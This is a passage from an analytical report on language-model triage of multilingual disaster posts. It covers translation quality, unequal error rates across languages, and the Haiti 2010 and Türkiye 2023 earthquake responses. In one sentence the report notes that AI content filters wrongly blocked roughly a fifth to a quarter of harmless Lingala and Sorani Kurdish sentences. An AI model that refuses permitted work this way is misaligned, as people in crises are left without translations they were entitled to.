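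The prompt may also have taught the model to rate forceful wording instead of need. Its six examples are public notices about COVID-19. The Critical one orders people to stop all non-essential movement "immediately", the High one makes masks mandatory, the Medium one urges people to keep their distance, and the Very Low one asks them to consider a mask. Many of the disaster scenarios read like official notices about what teams must do. A model could do well on these by ranking them by how forceful their verbs are, but that would not help it with the post about insulin, which contains no order or request.

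The study is a useful warning for an agency that wants to run a tiny model on a cheap laptop, but it provides almost no evidence about larger models. The much stronger models in the Indian health service study detected emergencies about as often in native script as in English.

### Whether people rated the scenarios consistently

Ticona and Anastasopoulos describe people's judgments as consistent across languages, unlike the model's. They recruited eight graduate students, two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi. For each scenario, one speaker of a language rated the English text and the other rated the translation, so any difference between the two ratings could come from the language or from the person.

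The first piece of evidence is that the groups used each of the six levels at similar rates. This is weak support, because two people could each rate 20 scenarios as Critical without choosing any of the same ones.

The second is a pair of matrices, one for people and one for Llama, which compare each scenario's English rating with its rating in translation. The researchers write that the human ratings rarely changed, which would put most scenarios on the matrix's diagonal. But the percentage they quote for people, 66.7% of Very Low scenarios moving to Low, appears only in the more scattered matrix. The percentages they quote for Llama appear in the other one. Each matrix covers 100 scenarios, so one can recover the counts and compare the number of matching ratings with the number expected by chance:

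expected matches = Σ (scenarios at a level in English × scenarios at that level in translation) / 100

| | Scattered matrix, probably people | Other matrix, probably Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Same rating in English and translation | 17 | 37 |
| Matches expected by chance | 22 | 34 |
| Critical in English | 7 | 31 |
| Critical in both | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest rating in English | Not Urgent | Medium |

The ratings in both matrices matched about as often as they would by chance, so whichever matrix shows the human ratings, it does not support the claim that the human raters were consistent.

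The scattered matrix is hard to believe as a record of human judgment. Two of its seven Critical scenarios became Not Urgent in translation. Each rating averages four people's scores, so four readers of the English would have had to judge a scenario critical when four readers of the translations saw almost no urgency in it. A mistake in the analysis, such as pairing ratings with the wrong scenarios, seems more likely. The raters may well have been consistent, even though the published numbers do not show it.

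In the matrix that probably belongs to Llama, each translated rating is an average over 13 languages, which hides the large swings in the earlier table. Ticona and Anastasopoulos interpret the many Medium and High ratings as excessive caution. But erratic ratings that lean somewhat high would produce the same averages, and all 31 scenarios that Llama rated Critical in English had lower average ratings in translation.

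### Translation scores for Arabic

If a model rates English more reliably than other languages, an agency could translate every post into English first. The standard test of crisis translation is TICO-19, a set of 3,071 English sentences about COVID-19 that human translators put into more than 35 languages in 2020. Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which counts the sequences of one to four words that a translation shares with a human one:

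BLEU = 100 × brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the machine translation that also appear in the human one, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on. If the machine translation is shorter, the brevity penalty is e^(1 − human length / machine length). Otherwise it is 1. By a common rule of thumb, translations that score 30 to 40 are understandable to good, and those that score above 60 are often better than human translations.

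Ticona and Anastasopoulos used a variant called spBLEU, which counts pieces of words. The table gives their scores for Modern Standard Arabic.

| Model | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, 1.2 billion parameters | 40.4 | 46.3 |
| Aya-101 | 24.9 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 5.3 | 21.1 |
| X-ALMA | 41.5 | 10.1 |

Three of the four models translated better into English, the direction triage needs, than out of it. The exception was X-ALMA, a specialized translation model that averaged only 10.0 into English across all 30 languages, probably because of how the researchers ran it.

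Some of the NLLB scores cannot be right. The model supposedly scored 5.6 from English into Latin American Spanish, one of the easiest languages for translation software, and 45.0 into Nigerian Fulfulde, one of the hardest. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues tested seven commercial systems on the same collection in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), and all seven scored above 50 into Spanish and below 5 into Fulfulde.

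The errors follow a pattern. In an alphabetical list of TICO-19's language codes, several of the NLLB scores fit the previous language much better than the one they are reported for. The next table compares NLLB's scores for translation into English with Google's. The two studies used slightly different measures, but that cannot explain gaps this large.

| Language and code | NLLB, as published | Google, same language | Google, previous language |
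|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (es-LA) | 14.5 | 53.2 | 14.3 (Dinka, din) |
| Persian (fa) | 57.4 | 43.8 | 53.2 (Spanish, es-LA) |
| Nigerian Fulfulde (fuv) | 45.8 | 26.4 | 43.9 (French, fr) |
| Hausa (ha) | 30.4 | 40.2 | 26.4 (Fulfulde, fuv) |
| Hindi (hi) | 39.1 | 58.7 | 40.2 (Hausa, ha) |

Dinka, a language of South Sudan, is in TICO-19 but not among the study's 30 languages. Someone probably matched scores from the full list to names from the shorter one, shifting every name after Dinka by one place. Arabic comes before Dinka in the alphabet, so its NLLB scores are probably correct, but the study's conclusions about which other languages NLLB handles well are unreliable.

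### Commercial translators in 2026

Bansal and colleagues' results are a better guide to current systems. They tested Google's and Microsoft's translation services and five LLMs, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives the range of BLEU scores among the systems that supported each language.

| Language | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 40.4–46.6 | 28.4–33.2 |
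| Swahili | 38.4–48.4 | 28.9–36.5 |
| Amharic | 26.2–38.2 | 5.6–13.4 |
| Lingala | 16.8–31.5 | 9.2–44.2 |
| Dinka | 5.0–14.3 | 3.0–4.5 |

Every system translated Arabic into English well by the usual rule of thumb. For Amharic and Lingala, some systems produced readable translations and others produced poor ones. The systems did worse when translating from English, so an agency needs people to check its replies more carefully than incoming posts. Gonella and colleagues avoid translating outgoing warnings by training a model to write them directly in the target language, but their four new languages are all European.

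The Arabic in TICO-19 is a human translation of edited English, so a high score does not show that a system can translate a Lebanese post about a flood. The sentences closest to real posts are 104 lines of medical conversation. The systems scored 29 to 36 on these lines and 53 to 55 on scientific text when translating from Spanish into English. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the systems had seen some of the scientific text in training, because it comes from public sources and the conversations do not.

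Translation systems with good average ratings can also make dangerous errors. Four people rated samples of the English output from 1 to 5, where 1 meant incomprehensible or critically wrong and 3 meant barely usable in a crisis. Microsoft's translations from Lingala averaged 3.6, but 7.1% of the sentences got a 1, so at that rate the classifier would receive an unusable translation of about one post in 14.

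Translation services sometimes return no translation. OpenAI's content filters wrongly blocked about 27% of the Lingala sentences and 17% to 21% of the Sorani Kurdish ones. Quality can also change without warning. Google's score for translating Somali into English fell from 37.6 in 2023 to 20.0 in 2025, then recovered to 39.7 in 2026, so an agency that tested the service only once, in 2023, would have missed the drop.

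### How a translation changes the urgency

BLEU gives "immediately" the same weight as any other word. Suppose the correct translation of a post is "All residents in the flood zone must evacuate immediately". If the software leaves out "immediately", the deadline is lost, but the sentence still scores 88 because all the remaining word sequences match and only the brevity penalty applies. If the software keeps "immediately" but writes "may" instead of "must", the order becomes permission, and the sentence scores 66. Both scores are in the range that is supposedly better than human translation.

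Losing the word "immediately" in translation could easily lower a rating in the study by Ticona and Anastasopoulos, because of the prompt's examples, only the Critical and High ones contain the word. They suggest that poor translation of such words explains some of the shifts in the human ratings. It does not explain Llama's ratings of the gas leak, which fell to Medium, Low and Not Urgent even though the Chinese, Marathi and Amharic translations all kept a word for "immediately".

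Other errors in their translations could mislead a person as well as a model. The Chinese version of the gas leak reads most naturally as a leak of "atmosphere". The Marathi version of the wind scenario mentions possible minor damage but omits the request for help. The Spanish version of the river scenario changes the instruction to open shelters to "opening shelters", which suggests that someone is already doing it.

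Translation can also turn a medical emergency into an expression of feeling. In the tests by Bansal and colleagues, Gemini translated a Fulfulde sentence about worrying chest pain as "My heart is aching and I am very troubled." The English is fluent, but nothing in it would lead a classifier to flag a medical emergency. Other errors exaggerate a problem and raise the ranking of posts that could wait. For example, a Lingala sentence about a likely recession came out as a prediction that the economy would "truly collapse".

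### Translating first or rating the original

The best argument for translating posts into English first is that they all end up in one queue. A model could rank Arabic posts perfectly against one another but rate each one level lower than it would the same post in English. Urgent Arabic posts would then wait behind less urgent English ones, and a test on Arabic alone might not reveal the problem. If every post is in English, the classifier at least applies the same scale to all of them. It can also learn from the much larger number of labeled English tweets.

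The drawback is that a classifier cannot recover what the translation has lost. For example, أنقذونا can mean "rescue us" or "they rescued us", and the translator has to choose one. A classifier that processes the Arabic could flag the post for human review because it is ambiguous, but that ambiguity is missing if the classifier receives only "they rescued us". Ticona and Anastasopoulos warn about this kind of error but did not test translation followed by classification. In the Indian health study, translating romanized messages into English did improve the sorting.

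Whether to translate messages before judging their urgency depends mainly on how well the classifier reads the original language. For an agency limited to very small models, translation is almost certainly worthwhile for a language such as Amharic. NLLB scored 36.8 from Amharic into English, against Llama's 1.4, and can also run on a local machine. Amharic comes before Dinka in the list, so its score was probably not misplaced. The agency would still need a better classifier, because this version of Llama was unreliable in English too.

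A separate translation step helps less when a strong model already reads Arabic well, and it adds cost and another chance for error. Short posts also give translation software little context. In *OpenWHO*, Merx, Suominen and colleagues (2025) tested translation of World Health Organization training materials into low-resource languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash beat a large version of NLLB by 4.8 points on a measure of overlapping characters and words when it translated whole documents, but most of this advantage disappeared when it translated one sentence at a time. Gemini made fewer outright mistranslations than NLLB but left out more information, which is a particular risk when a single phrase makes a post urgent. They tested only translation from English, and not into Arabic, so the results may differ for incoming Arabic posts.

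An agency could also rate both the original and the translation and use the higher rating, as the system for Sinhala and Odia flagged a text if any classifier did. Suppose 1,000 posts include 40 urgent ones, and each method finds 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If their errors are independent, using both increases the urgent posts found from 32 to about 38 and false alarms from 48 to about 94. The real gain would be smaller because the errors would overlap. The translator and the classifier could both misread an unfamiliar dialect word, and both methods might fail to rate a post about running out of insulin as urgent.

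## How unequal error rates affect people waiting for help

The fourth premise, that errors in triage delay help, holds only if responders act on the posts they see and the sender has no quicker way to reach them. A moderate gap in accuracy can, by simple arithmetic, halve the number of people whose requests anyone reads. It is much harder to establish whether this has happened in a real disaster. The best-documented cases, the 2010 earthquake in Haiti and the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye and Syria, provide good evidence that language can cut people off from responders but almost none about the effect of software errors.

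### A hypothetical flood in two languages

Suppose a flood hits a region where people speak two languages, A and B. The numbers in this example are invented. People write 10,000 posts in each language, and 200 of each are real requests for rescue. The classifier finds 90% of the requests in A and wrongly flags 2% of the other posts. In B, it finds 75% and wrongly flags 5%. Reviewers have time to read 300 flagged posts in each language, which they read in no particular order.

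| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests | 200 | 200 |
| Requests the classifier flags | 180 | 150 |
| Requests it misses | 20 | 50 |
| False alarms | 196 | 490 |
| All flagged posts | 376 | 640 |
| Precision | 48% | 23% |
| Real requests among the 300 posts read | about 144 | about 70 |
| Requests flagged but not read | about 36 | about 80 |

Multiplying the number of posts reviewers read by the classifier's precision shows that they reach about 144 requests in A (300 × 180/376) and 70 in B (300 × 150/640). Recall is only a sixth lower in B, but reviewers reach about half as many requests. More of B's requests go unread because the queue is too long (80) than because the classifier rejects them (50). To reach 144 requests in B, reviewers would need to read about 614 posts.

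False alarms therefore matter as much as recall when reading time is short. The gap in recall here is much wider than in the Indian health service study, where romanized spelling hardly changed recall but roughly doubled false alarms.

Most classifiers give each post a score and flag everything above a threshold, so reviewers could find more requests by reading the highest-scoring posts first. If the scores of requests and of other posts both follow bell curves of the same width, the top 300 posts would contain about 173 requests in A and 118 in B. This order helps both groups and narrows the gap between them from a half to about a third.

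### What a lower threshold would cost

Lowering the threshold makes the classifier flag more posts, so it misses fewer requests in B. The next table uses the same bell curves to estimate the effects of lowering the threshold and of raising it. As before, reviewers read 300 flagged posts in no particular order.

| Threshold in B | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flagged posts | Requests reached by reading 300 | Requests reached by reading all |
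|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 60% | 2% | 317 | about 114 | 121 |
| Original | 75% | 5% | 640 | about 70 | 150 |
| Lower | 90% | 15% | 1,647 | about 33 | 180 |

Lowering the threshold gives B the same recall as A and reduces the number of requests the classifier misses from 79 to 50. But if the reviewers still read only 300 posts, they reach fewer than half as many people as they did with the stricter threshold.

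With enough readers, the lower threshold is clearly better. It adds 30 real requests and 1,007 posts to read, or about 34 posts for each extra request. At ten seconds per post, that is less than three hours of work for one person, which is worth doing if 30 households are waiting on roofs. But the estimate assumes the readers know language B. If they have to translate each post first or wait for an interpreter, checking takes longer and the backlog grows.

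### When a missed request changes who gets help

The number of people helped depends on rescue capacity as well as on how many requests reviewers read. Suppose rescue teams can visit only 50 addresses in each language area, and reviewers have found more than enough requests in both. The accuracy gap then does not change how many people the teams help, but it can change which people they help if the 50 most urgent cases in B are among those nobody read.

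The gap has a larger effect when both areas share teams. If the teams can make 100 visits and choose at random from the 214 requests that reviewers have confirmed, about 67 visits go to speakers of A and 33 to speakers of B. Both groups have the same number of people in danger, and nobody has decided to favor A.

Other ways of getting help reduce the effect. Some people whose posts went unread will have telephoned, or a neighbor with a boat will have reached them. The software's errors may do little harm to speakers of B if they can call an emergency line and talk to someone in their own language. If the line operates only in A, both the software and the phone line put them at a disadvantage.

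### Four ways to lose a request

A request can fail to bring help for four different reasons, and a classifier's recall measures only one of them.

Some posts never enter the system. Al-Emadi and colleagues kept only about two million of their 94 million earthquake tweets, the ones that named a province, district or other specific location. Many of the rest came from people far away who didn't need help, but a request that gave only a street name could also have been dropped. Recall usually covers only the posts a system collects. If the software collects half of the requests in a language and the classifier finds 90% of those, the system's true recall is 45%, though the published figure may still be 90%.

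Other posts enter the system, but the classifier rejects them. This is the error that most studies count. It is hard to notice during an emergency because reviewers see the false alarms but not the rejected requests. A team may therefore ask for a stricter threshold to avoid wasting time on false alarms, without knowing how many people that would exclude.

A post that ranks too low stays in the queue, so it may only be delayed. If one reviewer spends ten seconds on each post, ranking a post 1,000 places too low delays it by almost three hours. But if higher-ranked posts keep arriving faster than reviewers can read them, reviewers will never reach it.

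Finally, responders may act on a post but go to the wrong place. This also affects other people, whom the team could have reached in that time. The mistake is easy to overlook because the records may show that someone handled the request. *Crisis MT* (Lewis, Munro and Vogel, 2011) gives an example from a practice exercise for an earthquake in Colombia. The software translated neighborhood names such as Puerta al Llano as ordinary Spanish words, producing names that a team could not have found on a map.

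A classifier cannot find people who never post a request. In Haiti in 2010, according to Lewis and colleagues, 83% of men and 67% of women had a cell phone, so about a third of women had no phone of their own to text from. After the 2023 earthquakes, much of the affected area had no electricity or stable mobile network for the first 48 hours.

Literacy also affects who can ask for help in writing. CLEAR Global's *Türkiye and Syria earthquakes* (2023), a briefing by a nonprofit that works on language in aid, gives literacy rates of 97% in Türkiye and 86% in Syria. In both countries women, especially older women, are less likely than men to be literate. Some native speakers of Kurdish can read and write only Arabic or Turkish, and deaf people may use a sign language that few interpreters know. More accurate software would do little for someone who cannot write a message, so an agency that relies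 on posts will still underestimate the needs of these groups.

### Haiti, 2010

The earthquake of January 12, 2010, destroyed much of Port-au-Prince, Haiti's capital, but most cell towers were soon working again. People could send texts, and most wrote in Haitian Creole, which few of the foreign responders understood. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2010), responders had designed the aid groups' usual system for sharing information among international teams, and it could not gather and prioritize information from Haitians.

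A small group set up a free number, 4636, and recruited volunteers to translate the texts. Munro (2010), who coordinated the translation, describes the process in *Crowdsourced translation for emergency response in Haiti*. Each volunteer translated a message into English, chose a category and marked the location on a map. The result went to responders in Haiti, mainly the US military, usually within ten minutes of the original text. About 2,000 people took part, and the project handled about 80,000 messages.

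Much of what the volunteers contributed was local knowledge. One message reported people trapped "nan Sakre Kè" ("in Sacred Heart"). The translator wrote "Sacred Heart Church", which told the rescue team what kind of building to look for. In the project's chat room, another volunteer asked about the word "akwatab", and others worked out that it was a water purification tablet. When someone needed the location of a neighborhood whose streets had no names on Google's map, a volunteer who knew the area supplied the coordinates.

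People did this triage without a classifier, so it provides little evidence about software errors. It does show that a language barrier can block urgent messages and that speakers of the language can remove that barrier within days.

#### Building a translator in five days

On January 19, a week after the earthquake, colleagues in Haiti asked Microsoft's translation team for a Creole machine translation system. The team released one in 4 days, 17 hours and 30 minutes, although it had started with no Creole data and nobody who knew the language (Lewis, 2010, *Haitian Creole*).

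The team found parallel texts, which contain the same content in both languages, in the Bible, government documents and an abandoned speech translation project at Carnegie Mellon University. Later versions also learned from the translated text messages sent to 4636. Creole spelling varied a great deal, which left even fewer examples of each form in the scarce data. The word *mwen* ("I" or "my"), for example, could appear as *m'*, *'m* or *m*, sometimes joined to the next word. The team expanded these short forms in the training data and in each new message. For translation into English, it also removed accents, because many people left them out of their text messages.

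An updated version scored 29.9 on BLEU for translation into English and 18.3 into Creole. By the usual rule of thumb, the first score is just below the range for understandable translations. But the test set had 550 sentences from the university's collection and only 36 from real text messages, so the score is very weak evidence of how well the system translated pleas for help.

Lewis and colleagues report that the 4636 project did not use the new statistical translators directly on its text messages. Relief workers apparently used Microsoft's translator in other ways, since about 5% of the requests for Creole translation in the following weeks and months seemed to concern relief. That estimate comes from about ten requests in a hand-checked sample of 200. Microsoft's translator came out about 12 days after the earthquake, too late for nearly everyone trapped under rubble.

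Haitian Creole was unusually easy to build a translator for, because its words have a simple structure and usable data already existed. An agency in 2026 would not need to build one, since general models already translate formal Creole text well. Speakers of a language that no system covers would still face the delay that Haitians faced in 2010, and volunteers would probably again be the quickest solution.

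#### Evidence of lives saved in Haiti

Munro writes that, according to the responders, the 4636 messages saved hundreds of lives and helped direct the first food and other aid to tens of thousands of people. The responders were in a good position to know, but the paper doesn't list rescues, explain how anyone arrived at the numbers, or estimate how many of these people would have received help anyway.

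Other accounts suggest that responders used the information unevenly. According to a report quoted by Nieman Lab, only a limited number of responders tried to use information from the public in their decisions, and they did not do so systematically. In *Open Source for Humanitarian Action*, published by Stanford Social Innovation Review, a responder named Verity said the volunteers' maps were no use to someone working 18 to 20 hours a day and overwhelmed with information. The article adds that this was far from everyone's experience.

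In a 2012 summary on the blog Jungle Light Speed, Munro advises future projects not to ask people for information that responders lack the capacity to act on. His advice supports the view that once volunteers could translate a message within minutes, a shortage of trucks, helicopters and crews probably limited the response more than a shortage of translated messages did.

### Türkiye and Syria, 2023

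By 2023, volunteers and researchers could build classifiers almost as quickly as their predecessors had recruited translators. The earthquakes that year killed at least 53,537 people in Türkiye and 8,476 in Syria. Many people trapped under collapsed buildings posted their addresses on Twitter, or relatives posted the addresses for them.

*Tweets Under the Rubble* (Toraman, Kucukkaya and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool, built within a few days, that finds calls for help in Turkish, extracts the details and maps them. The team collected about 1.8 million tweets from the first 12 hours after the earthquake. They labeled 1,000 tweets for training and testing, including 200 from before the earthquake. Their best classifier, which started from a Turkish language model, had an F1 of 98.30 out of 100. A second model extracted names, cities, addresses and people's condition with an average F1 of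 84.32.

The first score is much too high for a real stream of posts, because calls for help made up 41.8% of the labeled tweets. The team had searched for phrases such as "under the rubble". If precision and recall were both 98.3%, the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.2% of the other tweets. In the hypothetical flood, where only 2% of posts are requests, the same error rates would lower precision to 62% and F1 to about 76. The classifier would still be good, and better than the one for language A. However, only one person labeled each tweet, so it is unknown how often two people would have agreed. The category "calling for help" also combines trapped people with appeals for supplies.

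The average for details also hides a gap between the F1 for cities, 93.76, and the F1 for addresses, which rescuers need most, at only 71.13. In a demonstration on 1,000 other stored tweets, the tool flagged 473 as calls for help, extracted details from 423 and found map coordinates for 407. The other 66 flagged tweets, or 14%, did not appear on the map, though users could still read them in a list. The team removed locations outside the earthquake zone, but this would not catch a street placed in the wrong part of the right city. The paper does not report any check of whether the 407 locations were correct, or any use of the tool by rescue teams.

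#### A map that rescuers used

Rescuers did use another tool, *afetharita* ("disaster map"), which volunteers began building within hours. *Using Machine Learning to Aid Survivors and Race through Time*, an account on the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, explains how it worked. Software read the text in tweets and screenshots, extracted names, phone numbers and addresses, and put the requests on a map. At first the volunteers had no labeled examples of people's needs, so they tried general models that can sort text into any list of categories. Once they had labels, they fine-tuned Turkish models, which took about three minutes on one graphics processor.

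The volunteers focused on avoiding missed requests and chose a separate threshold for each type of need. They also debated which measure to optimize and considered this an ethical question. As the hypothetical flood shows, a threshold that misses fewer people is better only if someone can read the additional posts. False reports of collapsed buildings were already a serious problem for search teams during the first days.

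In *How an Open-Source Disaster Map Helped Thousands of Earthquake Survivors*, Gündoğmuş, one of the developers, reports that the map had 627,000 unique visitors. The account also cites an announcement in the first 72 hours that the map had helped AKUT, a Turkish search and rescue association, save 160 people. UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, reported soon after the earthquakes that teams under Türkiye's disaster agency had rescued 8,000 people. The 160 would equal 2% of that number.

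The figure of 160 rescues is more specific than the "hundreds of lives" in Haiti, but the account does not explain how the rescues were counted. Rescuers may have reached some of these people only because of the map. In other cases, they might already have known about the building from neighbors or a telephone call.

#### Whether the tools served Arabic speakers

People in the affected area spoke several languages. According to UNHCR, more than 1.7 million of the 15 million people in the ten worst-hit Turkish provinces, or about 11%, were Syrian refugees. CLEAR Global advised aid groups to communicate in at least Turkish, Arabic and Kurmanji, the main form of Kurdish in Turkey and Syria.

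Toraman and colleagues trained and tested their tool only on Turkish tweets, collected with Turkish search terms. A multilingual model scored almost as well on these tweets (98.05), so the team might have been able to extend the tool to Arabic, but the paper describes no attempt. The volunteers behind *afetharita* also tried a multilingual model before they settled on Turkish ones. Neither account mentions sorting Arabic posts.

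Better World Info's list of relief websites, *General Earthquake Info*, shows a similar pattern in the languages the sites offered. It describes *afetharita* as available in Turkish and English, and several other sites for reporting trapped people or urgent needs as available only in Turkish. The one site it lists with Arabic and Kurdish versions provided information such as shelter locations and important phone numbers. If the list is right, Arabic speakers could read where to go in Arabic but had to use another language to report someone under the rubble. The list is a weak source, and a website's language does not determine which languages its software can process.

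Suppose Syrian refugees posted as often as everyone else in the ten provinces, and only in Arabic. A tool that found 98% of the Turkish requests and none of the Arabic ones would still find about 87% of all requests. An agency could consider this a good result and not notice that the tool had missed every request from refugees. In reality, many refugees would have written in Turkish or asked a neighbor to post for them, so the tool would probably have missed fewer of their requests.

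None of these tools covered Syria. Al-Emadi and colleagues used a multilingual model but limited their study to Türkiye because they could get little social media data from Syria. Their published maps came from Mistral-NeMo, a 2024 model, so they cannot have guided rescuers in February 2023. The model found 99% of reports of missing people but only 40% of posts requesting or offering shelter, a difference much larger than most of the language gaps in tests of strong models.

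### No measured effect on rescues

The published accounts of these two responses give message and visitor counts, classification scores, and estimates by people involved in the work of how many lives were saved. None measures the effect on rescues. They don't compare how long speakers of different languages waited, or how many people rescuers reached with how many they would have reached without the tools.

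Such a comparison would need data, separated by language, on when each request was made, when someone read it and when help arrived. It would also have to account for other reasons one group might wait longer. After the 2023 earthquakes, Euronews (2023) quoted a humanitarian worker, Demircan, who was unsure whether there had been deliberate discrimination against refugees and emphasized economic inequality and the scale of the disaster. Even if every classifier had worked perfectly, refugees could have waited longer because of poverty, damaged roads, prejudice or the language of the emergency services.

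There are not even basic figures on how many people language barriers affected after the earthquakes. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported on a group called Respond that was recording testimonies about these barriers. Salah, a member of the group, said the lack of numbers was one of the biggest problems and called for surveys in Kurdish areas to count those affected.

The fourth premise is therefore plausible but unproven. Unequal error rates can delay help when reviewers have little time, teams rely on the reviewers' list, and people have no other way to call for help. The evidence from Haiti and Türkiye makes the first condition believable, but the size of the effect remains unknown. In 2023, the documented tools had apparently not been set up to process Arabic at all, which was a more basic problem than low accuracy.

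### Whether a flawed tool is better than none

Supporters of such tools can reply that a classifier with poor recall still finds some people whom nobody would otherwise have found. The hypothetical flood supports this reply. Reviewers who picked 300 posts in language B at random would expect to find six real requests, but with the flawed classifier they find about 70. If nobody on the team can read B and there is no translation, they find none.

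Lewis and colleagues make a similar case for machine translation. A rough translation into a widely spoken language lets many more people sort messages while speakers of the original language correct the mistakes. This is a strong argument for languages that few responders know. A reviewer who sees a garbled translation that mentions children and water can at least ask an interpreter to check that message first.

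But the alternative to a flawed tool is often better than nothing. In Haiti, the alternative was 2,000 volunteers who knew the language and often the streets. If an agency buys software instead of recruiting such people, it may reach fewer of those in danger. The tool can also do harm if the agency invites requests that nobody will read, because someone who believes help is on the way may stop trying to call or leave.

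A further objection is that dashboards, the maps and charts managers use to compare areas, can make a group look safe when its requests do not appear. Whether this happens depends on what the dashboard counts. The next table shows three possible dashboards for the hypothetical flood, in which the two groups have equal needs.

| What the dashboard counts | Language A | Language B | How B appears |
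|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged posts | 376 | 640 | Much worse off than A |
| Requests that reviewers have confirmed | 144 | 70 | Half as badly off as A |
| Flagged posts, if the software cannot process B | 376 | 0 | Completely safe |

Poor accuracy can make a group look safer than it is, but false alarms can make it look less safe. Here, the count of confirmed requests understates B's relative need by half, even though it seems like the most trustworthy count because a person has checked each request.

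Such a count can also widen the gap over time. Suppose the same numbers of posts arrive the next day, and a manager divides the 600 available readings according to the previous day's confirmed requests. A would get enough for all 376 of its flagged posts, leaving 224 for B. Reviewers would then reach 180 people in A and about 52 in B, down from 70. The total would rise from 214 to 232, so the manager would have good reason to think the change had worked.

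The argument that a flawed tool is better than none therefore holds for finding individual people, but not for comparing the needs of groups. Every confirmed request in B comes from a real person whom responders might otherwise have overlooked. But the number of confirmed requests is a poor guide to how many others are waiting, unless the agency has measured the software's errors in that language.

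A dashboard can avoid part of this problem by distinguishing a lack of reports from low need, as the maps by Al-Emadi and colleagues do with a separate "No Reports" category for districts. But a district total can still hide people within the district. If Turkish speakers in a town post hundreds of requests and the software misses those that refugees post in Arabic, the map shows high need there without indicating that the refugees' requests are missing.

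## Testing and human review for each language

An agency can correct for unequal errors only if it has measured them in each language. General benchmarks are little help, because hardly any contain emergency messages and none is likely to match the dialects, spelling and street names of a particular flooded city. The agency needs its own test before a disaster, a plan for which messages people will read during the disaster, and a way to check what the software rejects. All three take time from people who speak the language, who may be hard to find.

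### Testing before a disaster

For a useful test, an agency needs real messages in the local varieties and scripts, and speakers to label them. How far it can trust the measured recall depends on how many real requests the test contains. At 95% confidence:

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / number of real requests)

With 100 real requests and a measured recall of 75%, the margin of error is 8.5 percentage points either way. That is enough to distinguish 75% in one language from 90% in another, but not 85% from 90%. If 2% of posts are requests, speakers have to read about 5,000 posts to find 100. At ten seconds per post, that takes one person 14 hours, and the agency has to repeat the work in every language. Searching for likely phrases is quicker but fills the test with easy cases, as happened with the Turkish tool in 2023.

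The Indian health service study by Khullar and colleagues illustrates what good labels require. Medical experts wrote the rules and a list of emergency symptoms, and annotators applied them to 3,153 messages. To check the labels, annotators independently sorted 200 of the messages and agreed on 87.5% (a kappa of 0.74). Agreement ranged from 76.5% to 100% across languages and scripts, but each had only 16 or 17 messages in the check, so a single disagreement changed the result by about 6 percentage points. The samples were too small to show which languages were harder to label.

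Developers can also use the same labels to choose a prompt. Khullar and colleagues compared four prompts on 500 messages and kept the one with the best results. That prompt gave the model the rules and symptoms and asked for a label without step-by-step reasoning.

An agency short of speakers might have a language model do the labeling. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, by the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry group of AI developers, describes a test that should discourage this. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Government institutes from several countries tested safeguards with more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages. Automated judges' verdicts differed substantially from those of human experts in several of the languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has far more text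 online than Telugu, so an agency can't assume that an automated judge is reliable just because a language has plenty of data.

The forum's guidance is about weapons and hacking, but its advice on reporting applies equally to triage. The forum recommends reporting results for each language, and for each dialect or script where relevant, along with how much the human raters disagreed, instead of a single overall score.

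### A threshold for each language

A classifier may give lower scores to Arabic requests than to equally serious English ones, in which case a shared threshold would miss more of the Arabic requests. An agency with a labeled test set can correct this by scoring the real requests in each language and setting a separate threshold that 90% of them reach. With 100 requests in a language, that threshold depends on the ten or so with the lowest scores, so the agency should test it on a separate set of labeled messages.

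Achieving equal recall across languages can add a lot of reading time. In the hypothetical flood, raising recall in language B to 90% tripled the false-alarm rate, and reviewers who could not read more posts reached fewer people. An agency should therefore find out how many hours its reviewers have for each language before it chooses the thresholds.

A prompted LLM usually returns a label without a score, so the operator has to adjust the trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms through the instructions. The prompt in the Indian study instructed the model to choose "emergency" over "too vague" when either label seemed possible, and to assume the worst about unexplained bleeding. The effect of such wording may differ between languages, so each change needs to be retested in every language.

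### Sorting uncertain messages twice

Khullar and colleagues also tested a way to recover some missed emergencies without retraining the model. They call it uncertainty-based selective routing:

1. The model labels every message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to judge.
2. The system accepts the first two labels as final.
3. It sends each message labeled "too vague" back to the model with a second prompt. The model rewrites the message in clean native script, reasons step by step and chooses a label again.
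4. The second label replaces the first.

"Uncertainty" here means only that the model chose the "too vague" label. The system does not measure how likely the model is to be wrong.

| Model and script | Weighted F1, one pass | Weighted F1, with routing | Emergencies found, one pass | Emergencies found, with routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, native | 78.5 | 81.3 | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o, romanized | 75.9 | 82.5 | 64.3% | 69.3% |
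| Qwen3-80B, native | 78.2 | 80.7 | 65.4% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-80B, romanized | 70.5 | 76.4 | 63.9% | 71.5% |

With routing, GPT-4o did slightly better on romanized messages than on native script, and Qwen3-80B's gap in weighted F1 narrowed from 7.7 points to 4.3. The second pass covered 24% of messages for GPT-4o and 16% for Qwen3-80B, so the models produced 76% and 85% fewer output tokens, respectively, than with the longer prompt on every message.

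Recall cannot fall under this design because the second pass can only add emergency labels, not remove them. The second pass raised recall by 3 to 8 percentage points, but even after routing, the models missed more than a quarter of emergencies.

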